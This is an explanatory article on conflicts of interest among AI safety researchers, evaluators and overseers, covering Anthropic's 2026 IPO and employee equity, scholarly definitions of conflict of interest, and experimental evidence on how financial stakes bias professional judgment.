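# Financial Stakes in AI Companies Among Safety Researchers and Overseers

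## Who holds a stake in AI companies, and how large it is

A person has a financial stake in an AI company if they stand to gain or lose something of monetary value depending on the company's success or its goodwill toward them. Shares are the most obvious example, but salaries, consulting fees and research grants also count. The stakes discussed here are those of people whom others rely on to judge whether the most capable AI systems are safe.

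The companies that train those systems are called frontier developers. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Three groups examine their work. The developers' own safety staff decide, or advise the managers who decide, whether a new model has passed its tests and what safeguards it needs before release. Outside evaluators and researchers, who work at nonprofits, universities, private firms and government institutes, decide which dangers to test for and what to publish about the results. Officials and trustees decide what a developer must do. Legislators and regulators make and apply the law, while trustees and independent directors supervise management from within the company's legal structure.

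Anthropic has a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Their role requires them to have no stake in the company. Anthropic's safety staff normally do have one, since AI developers pay a large part of their employees' wages in equity.

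### How equity pay works

Equity means shares in a company, or rights to shares. When a company grants equity to a new employee, it promises a number of shares or options that the employee will come to own in stages, a process called vesting. A common schedule in American technology companies lasts four years, with a one-year "cliff". Under this schedule, an employee granted 4,800 shares gets nothing if they leave after eleven months. At twelve months, 1,200 shares vest at once, and then 100 more vest each month until the end of the fourth year. Employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested shares, so someone thinking of resigning can work out what each further month is worth.

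Equity that vests may be a share or an option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share and is worth the same as one. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, which the company usually sets at the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. Exercising an option gains the holder the share price minus the strike price, or nothing if the share price is lower. Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average strike price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity, according to filings summarised in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At a share price of $83, the average option gains its holder $80.09, nearly the full value of a share. An option with a strike price of $83 gains nothing at a share price of $74 and $37 at a share price of $120, so its holder's gain depends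 on how the company does after the grant.

Exercising an option in an unlisted company costs money, often with tax on top, and leaves the employee with a share that is hard to sell. Wealth advisers sell help with these decisions. Aspiriant's guide for Anthropic staff, *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), includes questions about when their equity vests, whether they can exercise options before a listing, and how much of their net worth is tied to the company.

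An initial public offering (IPO) gives staff a market for their shares, but they still cannot sell at will. Holders have usually signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some months after the IPO. American securities rules also impose delays. According to *Shares eligible for future sale*, standard prospectus wording published by the law firm Cooley, people who received shares as pay under an exemption called Rule 701 must wait 90 days from the prospectus before selling under that rule, although a company can register shares from its staff plans on a separate form, which opens them to sale. After the lock-up ends, companies commonly let employees trade only during set windows, and the law forbids trading on important information that the public lacks. A safety researcher who knows of an alarming unpublished test result may therefore have to keep the shares until the result is public.

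Anthropic also lets staff pledge equity to charity and matches their pledges. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of them take part. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every share pledged by newer employees. The higher match reportedly applied to as much as half of a grant, and the lower one to as much as a quarter. If an early employee with 100,000 shares pledged 50,000, the company would add another 150,000. At $83 a share, charity would receive $16.6 million and the employee would keep $4.15 million. A pledge therefore reduces the employee's personal gain from a rising share price, but the match multiplies a charitable gift whose value also depends on that price.

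Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, the pledges by Anthropic's staff are worth about $23 billion and the company's matching shares roughly $53 billion. This ratio of 2.3 to 1 implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock earns the higher match. Anthropic's seven cofounders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, some $112 billion at the IPO price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force.

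### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes the shares that would be created if holders exercised all options and similar rights. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

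Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the combined wealth of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This is close to the total from the filings, where 1.8 billion options at a gain of $80.09 each and 1.1 billion units at $83 each come to about $235 billion. The $44 million average excludes the cofounders, who each hold around $20 billion.

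Hardly any Anthropic employees are likely to hold close to the mean of $44 million. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites Reuters for an estimate by the investment firm Hill that 598 employees, excluding the founders, have at least $100 million. Cameron cites another Hill estimate, that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million. If 2,800 is right, they are slightly over half the workforce, and the median employee has a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. The other 2,500 would each have less than $10 million, or less than $25 billion together. The upper half would then hold at least $207 billion, nearly nine tenths of the total.

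These estimates come from a model, and none of them separates safety staff from engineers or salespeople. They also describe wealth on paper, which can include unvested equity. Still, they are enough to establish the order of magnitude. For someone earning, say, $500,000 a year, $10 million is twenty years' pay before tax. The spread matters as much as the size. Early recruits got more shares at lower strike prices, so two safety researchers who sign the same report on the same AI model may have sums at risk that differ by a factor of fifty, and a reader cannot tell which of them has more at risk.

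Nearly all of this wealth is still in Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 10% of their locked-up holdings from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts that first batch at up to 315 million shares. Another 35% of staff holdings becomes eligible for sale after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, according to Fore. Other locked-up shares become eligible on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. MarketWatch counts 1.7 billion more on the second full trading day after the annual results, with further batches roughly every two weeks after each later earnings report. The lock-up lasts at most 180 days for most holders and at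 most 365 for the cofounders. On this schedule, the staff as a group must keep at least 90% of their locked-up equity into 2027, even if their opinion of the company changes before then.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell below the offer price the following week to a low of $73.85, and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had reached a record of about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The table uses these prices to value the options and shares counted in Cameron's report, rounded to the nearest $5 billion, and a single holding of ordinary shares worth $10 million at the offer price.

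| Date (2026) | Share price | All staff equity | One holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November (offer) | $83.00 | $235 billion | $10.0 million |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $275 billion | $11.7 million |
| Week of 23 November (low) | $73.85 | $210 billion | $8.9 million |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 | $305 billion | $12.8 million |
| 3 December | about $120 | $345 billion | $14.5 million |

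Between the low and 3 December, less than two weeks later, the mid-sized holding gained more than $5 million. AiSeek notes that the rebound coincided with debate about the company's growth and spending and about proposals to slow some AI development. This timing does not show that the proposals moved the price, but a slowdown plausibly could, and safety staff might be asked to recommend one.

No comparably exact figure is available for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's last valuation, as of June, as $852 billion, somewhat below Anthropic's at the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of the company its staff own. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own because it is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its employees receive Alphabet stock. They can sell vested shares on an established market. The value of those shares depends on search and advertising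 as well as AI, so a setback to one model would presumably cost them proportionately less than it would cost someone at Anthropic. Anthropic's $44 million figure can't be assumed to hold for either company.

### Other channels

Equity draws attention because of its size, but the three groups also receive money in several other ways, some of which do not appear in a share register.

*Salary* ties safety staff to a developer even if they hold no shares, and the tie is stronger for those who need it to pay a mortgage. *Fees* create a similar tie for an outside evaluator hired to test a model, since the developer can give its next contract to someone else. *Free model access*, which includes usage credits and early access to unreleased models, may cost the developer little, but an evaluator who loses it may have nothing to evaluate. The *hope of a future job* can give a graduate student or a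 junior official a stake without any payment or contract. That stake is worth what the job would pay, which can be roughly estimated from the figures above.

*Grants* may come from a developer directly or from people whose wealth consists of its shares. The employee pledges will put billions of dollars into charitable accounts, and Anthropic has also set up its own fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to this fund and said that it might explore large donations to traditional nonprofits. It ruled out using the equity for lobbying or political giving, though it has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. Canelakes estimates that the next such point is near $124.50 a share, and the price on 3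 December came within two dollars of it. A nonprofit that hopes for a donation can therefore have reason to want the share price to rise even if it owns no shares.

People can also hold a stake in Anthropic indirectly, through their investment portfolios. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, so anyone who owns shares in those companies indirectly owns a small part of Anthropic. This includes DeepMind researchers paid in Alphabet stock. Anthropic will soon join the Nasdaq 100, according to the German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). Funds that track the index will then have to buy its stock, so an official or trustee could acquire a small stake through an ordinary retirement fund without choosing to.

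One person can have several of these stakes at once. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. Before starting, he gave an unusually full account of his stakes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*: reliance on a particular salary, equity that could weaken his will to push for things that hurt the company commercially, and public AI-related stocks he already owned. He planned to stay financially comfortable with leaving and with all of these losing value, but still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

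People object to such stakes on two grounds. The first is that a stake makes the holder's judgment unreliable. A researcher with $10 million in a developer's shares may unintentionally find its models safer than they are. The second is that the holder shares responsibility for what the developer does. If building these systems is wrong, someone who helps build them and profits from it is partly to blame. Either objection can hold without the other, since a researcher could judge every model accurately while helping a company do harm, or have badly skewed judgment while working for a company that does nothing wrong. Selling the shares would partly address the first objection, but it would do little to address the second if the researcher kept working for the developer.

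## What a conflict of interest is

Scholars define a conflict of interest as a situation in which someone whose judgment others rely on also has an interest that could distort it. This is narrower than the everyday use of the phrase, which is often a polite way to accuse someone of corruption. Medicine, law and government all have rules, based on this idea, about stakes that might make a person's judgment unreliable. A safety researcher who owns shares in the company whose models she tests has a conflict of interest from the day she acquires them, even if every report she signs is accurate.

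### Three definitions

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave the standard account in 1993 and reprinted it in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2004). He defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose the professional's role serves, such as a patient's health or the integrity of research. For someone who tests AI models, it is an accurate judgment of how safe they are. Secondary interests include money, promotion and the wish to help a friend. Thompson thinks they are usually legitimate and sometimes a necessary part of professional life. Safety researchers need to be paid, for example, but their salary or shares become a problem when they could weigh more in a decision than they should.

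The philosopher Michael Davis published his definition of a conflict of interest with Andrew Stark in 2001. Under it, a person has a conflict if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. Davis counts as an interest any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that tends to make the judgment less reliable than it would normally be.

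*Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses a university vice-president who wants an engineering professor to sit on a committee that awards research grants, although the professor is applying for one. The vice-president proposes that the professor take no part in decisions about that application. Davis finds this inadequate because the professor would still be judging rival applications for the same limited funds and might mark them down. The professor might also notice the temptation, overcorrect and mark them up. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. In his view, the professor is still competent, but other people now have less reason to rely on that competence.

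In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, then the medical branch of the National Academies, adapted Thompson's account for hospitals, universities and journals. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgment or actions". Including actions matters because a person can judge a question correctly and still act on the wrong considerations.

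The Institute also treats conflicts as a matter of degree. A conflict is more severe when undue influence is more likely, which depends on how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. It is also more severe when the possible harm is greater, which depends on what is at risk, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Suppose two safety researchers each hold $10 million in their employer's shares. One runs a fixed list of test questions and reports the score, and a colleague outside the company repeats the test. The other decides alone whether an ambiguous result counts as dangerous. The second researcher's conflict is much more severe because that researcher has more discretion and no independent reviewer.

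The three definitions usually cover the same cases, but they can differ on someone with two duties, such as a researcher who owes an employer confidentiality and the public a warning. The Institute calls this a conflict of obligation, because either duty could plausibly come first. Davis's definition is broad enough to count loyalty to the employer as an interest if it makes the researcher's judgment less reliable.

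A definition this broad has the drawback that it can count much of a field as conflicted. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) applied it literally in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and counted a conflict wherever at least one author had a company affiliation. They found conflicts in 27.65% of papers overall and in more than a third of those from 2024. They do not allege misconduct, and they acknowledge that other ways of counting are plausible. Because they did not assess whether a paper's findings could help or hurt the author's employer, their results are a better measure of the field's ties to industry than of how many judgments are at risk.

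All three definitions describe circumstances that exist before the person decides anything, so the National Academies call the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". People with a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. That may be true, but outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, and seriously trying to would be intrusive. Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung also say that officials may deceive themselves about their own motives, according to Harsha's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*.

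People who can check a result can judge the work and ignore the interests behind it. But many people who depend on a professional's decision lack the expertise to check it, and experts may find a mistake only after it has done damage. The National Academies add that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. Whether a new AI model is safe enough to release is often such a decision.

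### Bias, bribery, appearances and institutional corruption

A conflict of interest is a risk that judgment will be distorted, whereas bias is the distortion itself. A tester with no stake may still be biased, for example by trusting a model too much because it writes well, and a tester with a large stake may get everything right. An accurate report therefore doesn't show that the shareholder who wrote it had no conflict. If money did distort a report, the National Academies regard that as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct, which needs different procedures.

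An evaluator who takes a bribe from a developer to leave out a finding has already betrayed the people who rely on the report. Davis therefore holds that a bribe generally creates something worse than a conflict of interest, though the offer of one can create a conflict, according to a passage quoted in the review essay *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004). Equity pay involves no such bargain. The developer grants the shares before the researcher has found anything and never has to mention them again.

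Davis says a conflict is merely apparent when more information would dispel the appearance. If a researcher sold her shares last year but a newspaper still lists her as a shareholder, she appears to have a conflict, and a record of the sale would show that she doesn't. A researcher who kept her shares has a real conflict even if she is scrupulously honest. The National Academies object to policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast suggests that a conflict is actual only when the person misbehaves.

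Institutional corruption is a problem with an organisation or a whole field, and it can arise even if every member is honest. In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (Lessig, 2013), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig defines it as a systemic and strategic influence that undermines an institution's effectiveness by diverting it from its purpose or making that purpose harder to achieve. He compares it to holding a magnet near a compass. The influence is systemic if it is regular and predictable, and strategic if someone uses it to bring about the deviation. It may be lawful and perhaps even ethical by current standards. Loss of public trust counts when the institution needs trust to do its job.

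Suppose that every organisation that tests AI models depends on developers for its next contract. Each reports its results truthfully, but none proposes to study a danger that its clients would rather leave alone, so the field as a whole fails to find dangers it exists to find. This meets Lessig's 2013 definition if the developers use their contracts to steer the field, but not if they simply want testing done, because the definition requires the influence to be strategic. Lessig's later, shorter definition, which the University of Chicago Magazine reported from a lecture series, drops that requirement and covers any influence within an "economy of influence" that weakens an institution's effectiveness. It fits the example better, since dependence can do the same damage whether or not anyone planned it.

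Lessig accepts that an influence can corrupt an institution in his sense and still do more good than harm, so he doesn't intend the term as a condemnation. As a remedy, *Theories of Institutional Corruption* recommends changing an institution's rules, incentives and sources of support, whereas the usual approach is to find and remove corrupt individuals. Replacing every evaluator in the example above with a more honest one would achieve nothing.

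### What an employee believes and what an employee wants

A financial stake can lead an honest employee to a bad decision in two ways, which Carlsmith distinguished when a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting Anthropic equity. The first is "epistemic bias", in which the stake distorts what the employee believes, for instance about the results of a safety test. The second is a "more straightforward misalignment", in which the employee's beliefs are accurate but the employee now gains when the company does, and what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world.

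Suppose a researcher owns $10 million of shares in an AI company and must advise on whether to release its new model. She expects the release to raise the share price by 5%, which would earn her $500,000. The evidence, read fairly, implies a 2% chance of a serious accident. If the money distorts her beliefs, she may read ambiguous results generously, put the chance at 0.5% and sincerely recommend release. If it affects only what she wants, she reports 2% and recommends release anyway, because she would gain the $500,000 and an accident would mostly hurt other people.

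A second researcher without shares could catch the mistaken 0.5% by going through the same evidence, but would find no error in an honest 2%. To deal with the misalignment, the company would have to give the decision to someone else or remove the researcher's financial stake in it. In the misalignment case, an outside reader can trust the researcher's figures and should doubt only her recommendation.

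The Institute of Medicine's definition covers both routes because it mentions actions as well as judgment. Davis's definition fits the second less easily, since the researcher's judgment of the evidence is as reliable as ever. The 2004 review essay makes a similar objection with the example of a person whose financial interests tempt them to violate their official duties. Davis might call this a breach of loyalty, but the essay argues that a conflict of interest causes the disloyalty. Under its rival definition, a person has a conflict when their own interests, or their desire to help or harm someone else, make it difficult to carry out the duties of their position.

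Carlsmith's argument also explains why the shareholder's gain is the secondary interest here. Anthropic's stated mission is, roughly, to do what is best for the world regarding AI, and he infers that preventing this kind of misalignment is in some sense part of every employee's job. If a company claimed only to maximise profit, an employee who favoured the share price would be doing what the employer asked, but the public would have no less reason for concern.

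### Friends, status and ideology

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the smoker's experts had worked for nothing. The judge considered the unpaid experts more biased because they had devoted their careers to the research. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) opens with this case to show what can go wrong when people treat convictions and payments as the same kind of problem.

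Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an interest. First, it must be possible, at least in theory, to eliminate a conflict. An investigator can sell shares, for example, but can't undo scientific training. Second, a conflict pushes judgment in a consistent direction, as when company sponsorship favours the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can win it on either side of a debate. Third, a conflict can have effects far beyond one person, since a sponsor can pay for a whole body of research. They accept that personal relationships can also create conflicts, although their effects rarely spread as far as those of money.

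Bero and Grundy also worry about exclusion, and cite an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, from which some experts had to step aside because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every such recusal preceded a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a drug, so in practice the rule against strong opinions kept out only critics. Instead of recusal, Bero and Grundy recommend that panel members describe their backgrounds and views openly, and that organisers choose people who disagree.

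Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that financial and non-financial conflicts do not differ meaningfully in concept and differ little in practice. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, goes further, suggesting that moral interests may be "a more potent source of conflict than money". A doctor who acts on a moral conviction protects their integrity and may also win the respect of colleagues who share it. Some regulators already take non-financial interests into account. NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, counts a clear public statement on the matter under review as a personal interest, according to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*.

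Most of the medical literature agrees with Wiersma and her colleagues. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 publications and found that 96% treated competing non-financial interests as conflicts, while about 3% did not. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the review included only publications that discussed non-financial conflicts, and people who doubt that the category exists have less reason to discuss it. Nearly half of the publications were editorials, letters and similar pieces, and only six discussed an actual instance in research or publication.

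Some people at AI companies think that their colleagues influence them more than their shares do. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee with equity listed several sources of bias: his social environment, a stable and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. He thought the value of his equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of his bias. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, so the fact that they don't consciously think about money is weak evidence that it doesn't affect them. The objection is fair, but people may also fail to notice how their friends influence them. Such testimony can't show which influence is stronger, and *Understanding "interests"* (2025) notes that researchers have studied non-financial conflicts less than financial ones.

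Bero and Grundy's rules are more useful when applied to each interest separately. An employee's friendships and status within a developer look much like conflicts of interest. They usually favour the employer, they affect the whole staff, and the employee could in theory give them up by leaving. Ideology and prior public commitments are different. One researcher may have spent ten years predicting a catastrophe and another ten years dismissing the danger, and each would be embarrassed to be wrong. Neither can give up a reputation, and excluding both would remove two people who know the subject. As Bauer and colleagues point out, the people with the fewest such interests are also likely to know the least. Putting both researchers on the panel makes more sense.

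Money is still just as much of a concern. The National Academies concede that financial gain is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests, but they think it reasonable for rules to focus on it because it is easier to measure and therefore to regulate fairly. Even if an employee's friends matter more to them than their shares, selling the shares removes one of the two pressures.

### Four cases

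#### A spouse's shares

Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left it in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, to study how to detect and contain dangerous AI capabilities. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A reader commenting on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he would do anything about it.

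Karnofsky replied that his wife had no current plan to sell all of her equity. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them would make little difference because he could not claim impartiality while married to the company's president. He wrote that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide how to weigh it. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that he expected the measures he advocated to lower the value of the equity if they affected it at all.

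He was right to call this a conflict under all three definitions. The shares belonged to his wife, but people ordinarily care about a spouse's interests and share in a spouse's wealth. His argument against selling is weaker. The marriage would still have been a source of conflict after a sale, but the Institute of Medicine's criteria also include the value of the interest, and a cofounder's equity is very large. His point about the measures he advocated is evidence against bias, although the most informative comparison is with what he would have advocated without a stake, which nobody can observe.

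His role at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants, which limited the harm a distorted judgment could do. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help develop its safety strategy. The move made the conflict more severe because it brought him closer to the company's decisions. It also made the conflict more obvious, since people do not expect a company's employee to be independent of it.

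#### An index fund

Suppose an official has $200,000 in a retirement fund and Anthropic makes up 5% of it. If Anthropic's share price fell 20%, the official would lose $2,000 of a $10,000 stake, while an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million. The official's interest is technically a conflict, but a rule disqualifying everyone with such a fund would exclude much of the qualified workforce. Fung and Thompson criticise a real rule of this kind, which barred an education economist from working on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, had student debt.

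The National Academies warn that even small gifts can influence a doctor, but this is partly because gifts build a relationship with the company's representatives, which an index fund doesn't do. However, the stake grows with the scope of the decision. If half of an official's $200,000 index fund is in AI-related companies, a law that cut the value of all of them by 20% would cost the official $20,000. An index fund is therefore a more serious concern for someone who regulates the whole industry than for someone who tests a single model.

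#### Equity pledged to charity

A conflict of interest can remain after a pledge to charity. Suppose an early Anthropic employee pledges 50,000 of 100,000 shares under the three-for-one match, so that the charity would receive 200,000 shares. Before the pledge, a $10 fall in the share price would cost the employee $1 million. Afterwards, it would cost the employee $500,000 and the charity $2 million, raising the total loss to people and causes the employee cares about from $1 million to $2.5 million.

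How much this matters depends on how much the employee cares about the charity, and people who pledge half their wealth presumably care a lot. A charity's income is a worthy interest but still secondary to judging safety accurately. The pledge may ease Carlsmith's problem of selfish motives but leave his problem of distorted beliefs largely in place. It could even make leniency easier to justify, since the employee can see a higher share price as good for the world.

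#### A stake in a rival developer

An evaluator who owns OpenAI shares and tests an Anthropic model is in much the same position as Davis's professor on the grant committee. A harsh report might send customers to OpenAI, which gives the evaluator a reason to be harsh. But if the report describes a danger common to all advanced models, it might lead to regulation that hurts both companies, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Bero and Grundy's test of a consistent direction therefore gives a clear answer only once the type of finding is known. Under Davis's definition, the stake is a conflict of interest if it makes the evaluator's judgment less reliable, whichever way it pushes.

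The direction of bias is even harder to predict for a Google DeepMind researcher, whose Alphabet stock gives her a stake in a rival of Anthropic and, indirectly, in Anthropic itself. If she reviews an Anthropic model, an outsider who knows exactly what she holds still can't tell whether to correct her findings for a bias toward Anthropic or against it.

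## How financial interests affect judgment

An honest researcher who owns shares in an AI company can come to believe its models are safer than they are. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People who want a conclusion to be true examine the evidence for it less critically than the evidence against it. Experimenters have produced the effect with a few dollars at stake, and even with none. The size of the effect among professionals with large sums at stake is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

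### How honest people reach convenient conclusions

Suppose a safety researcher sends a model 200 dangerous requests, and an automatic grader marks six of the answers as harmful. She hopes the model will pass, so she rereads those six and finds that the grader misjudged two. She reports four harmful answers, or 2%. Both corrections are right, but she does not reread the other 194 answers, and the grader missed four harmful ones among them. The true figure is eight, or 4%, twice what she reported.

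A financial interest can lead people to apply an uneven standard of proof to evidence. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of this, in which people ask "Can I believe it?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe it?" about one they dislike. When the evidence about a new AI model is ambiguous, someone with a financial stake in the model will usually find enough support to believe it is safe, but not enough to feel forced to believe it is dangerous.

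Moore and Loewenstein also try to explain why people don't notice self-interest affecting their judgment. In their account, self-interest works through fast, effortless mental processes that people can't observe, just as they can't observe how their brains judge the distance to a chair. Professional duty depends more on slow, deliberate thought. By the time a researcher starts to consider her duty, self-interest has already affected which facts come to mind, and a heavy workload leaves her less able to correct for it.

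Two features of professional work worsen the bias that financial interests create. An auditor considering a harsh report knows which managers it will hurt, while the investors it would protect are mostly strangers. A safety researcher who might delay a colleague's launch is in a similar position. Lapses also tend to start small, and anyone who accepted one has to admit that it was wrong in order to object to the next. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their version of this account "moral seduction" theory in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

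Some of the underlying psychology is now in doubt. Moore and Loewenstein rely partly on experiments in which people supposedly pursued goals without knowing that researchers had planted them, and Harris and colleagues failed to reproduce two such results in 2013. The narrower claim, that people with a stake misjudge evidence and underestimate how much they do so, has more direct support.

### The lawsuit experiments

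People's sense of what is fair shifts with what they stand to gain. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants in the role of the ten-hour worker thought, on average, that this worker should get $35.24, while those in the role of the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair. At the same hourly rate, the ten-hour worker would have received $35.71. Equal hourly pay and something closer to equal total pay are both respectable principles, and each group leaned towards the one that favoured it.

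Babcock, Loewenstein and their coauthors then studied this self-serving bias in a mock lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the best-known version, from 1995. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each participant guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

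Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the other pairs. Both groups had the same facts and incentives when they negotiated, so the difference must come from how they had read the file. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. A safety researcher with equity is like the participants who knew their roles from the start, since she usually has her shares before she sees the test results.

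The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when participants knew their roles before reading. But the effect was substantially smaller, and their statistical reanalysis gave most of the credibility to no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because they could trace the fall in settlements to how participants weighed the legal arguments. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also concluded from their own experiments that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

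Babcock and colleagues then tested a way to reduce the bias. They gave the case to 98 business students, whose course grades depended on the outcome, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |

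Telling people about the bias had no effect. In earlier work by the same group, participants who had heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Writing down the weaknesses helped because it made people look at evidence they would otherwise have neglected. The sample was small, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Still, the exercise takes little effort, and a company could ask for a list of weaknesses before anyone signs a safety report.

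A role can also bias people's judgment after they have left it. In Engel and Glöckner's *Role Induced Bias in Court*, participants who had acted as prosecutor or defence counsel later had to predict the court's ruling, with a substantial reward for accuracy. Their predictions still favoured the side they had represented.

### Auditors and their clients

Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company hires and pays them. An evaluator under contract to an AI developer is in much the same position. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms judged five difficult cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside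 investor who might buy into it. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

The difference is modest, about 0.4 approvals per auditor over the five cases, and would arise by chance about one time in 27. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. But the experimenters had changed only a few words on a page. There was no real client, and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Neither age nor experience affected the results.

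In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of money from that of the role. They put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same file on a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming close to the opinion of eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

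The agents apparently believed their figures, because anyone merely pretending to agree with a client would have stopped at this point, when agents were paid for honesty rather than partisanship. They knew their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought they had gone $0.89 million too high, and the buyers' agents thought they had gone $0.13 million too low. Their estimates implied a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, but the actual gap was $7.8 million.

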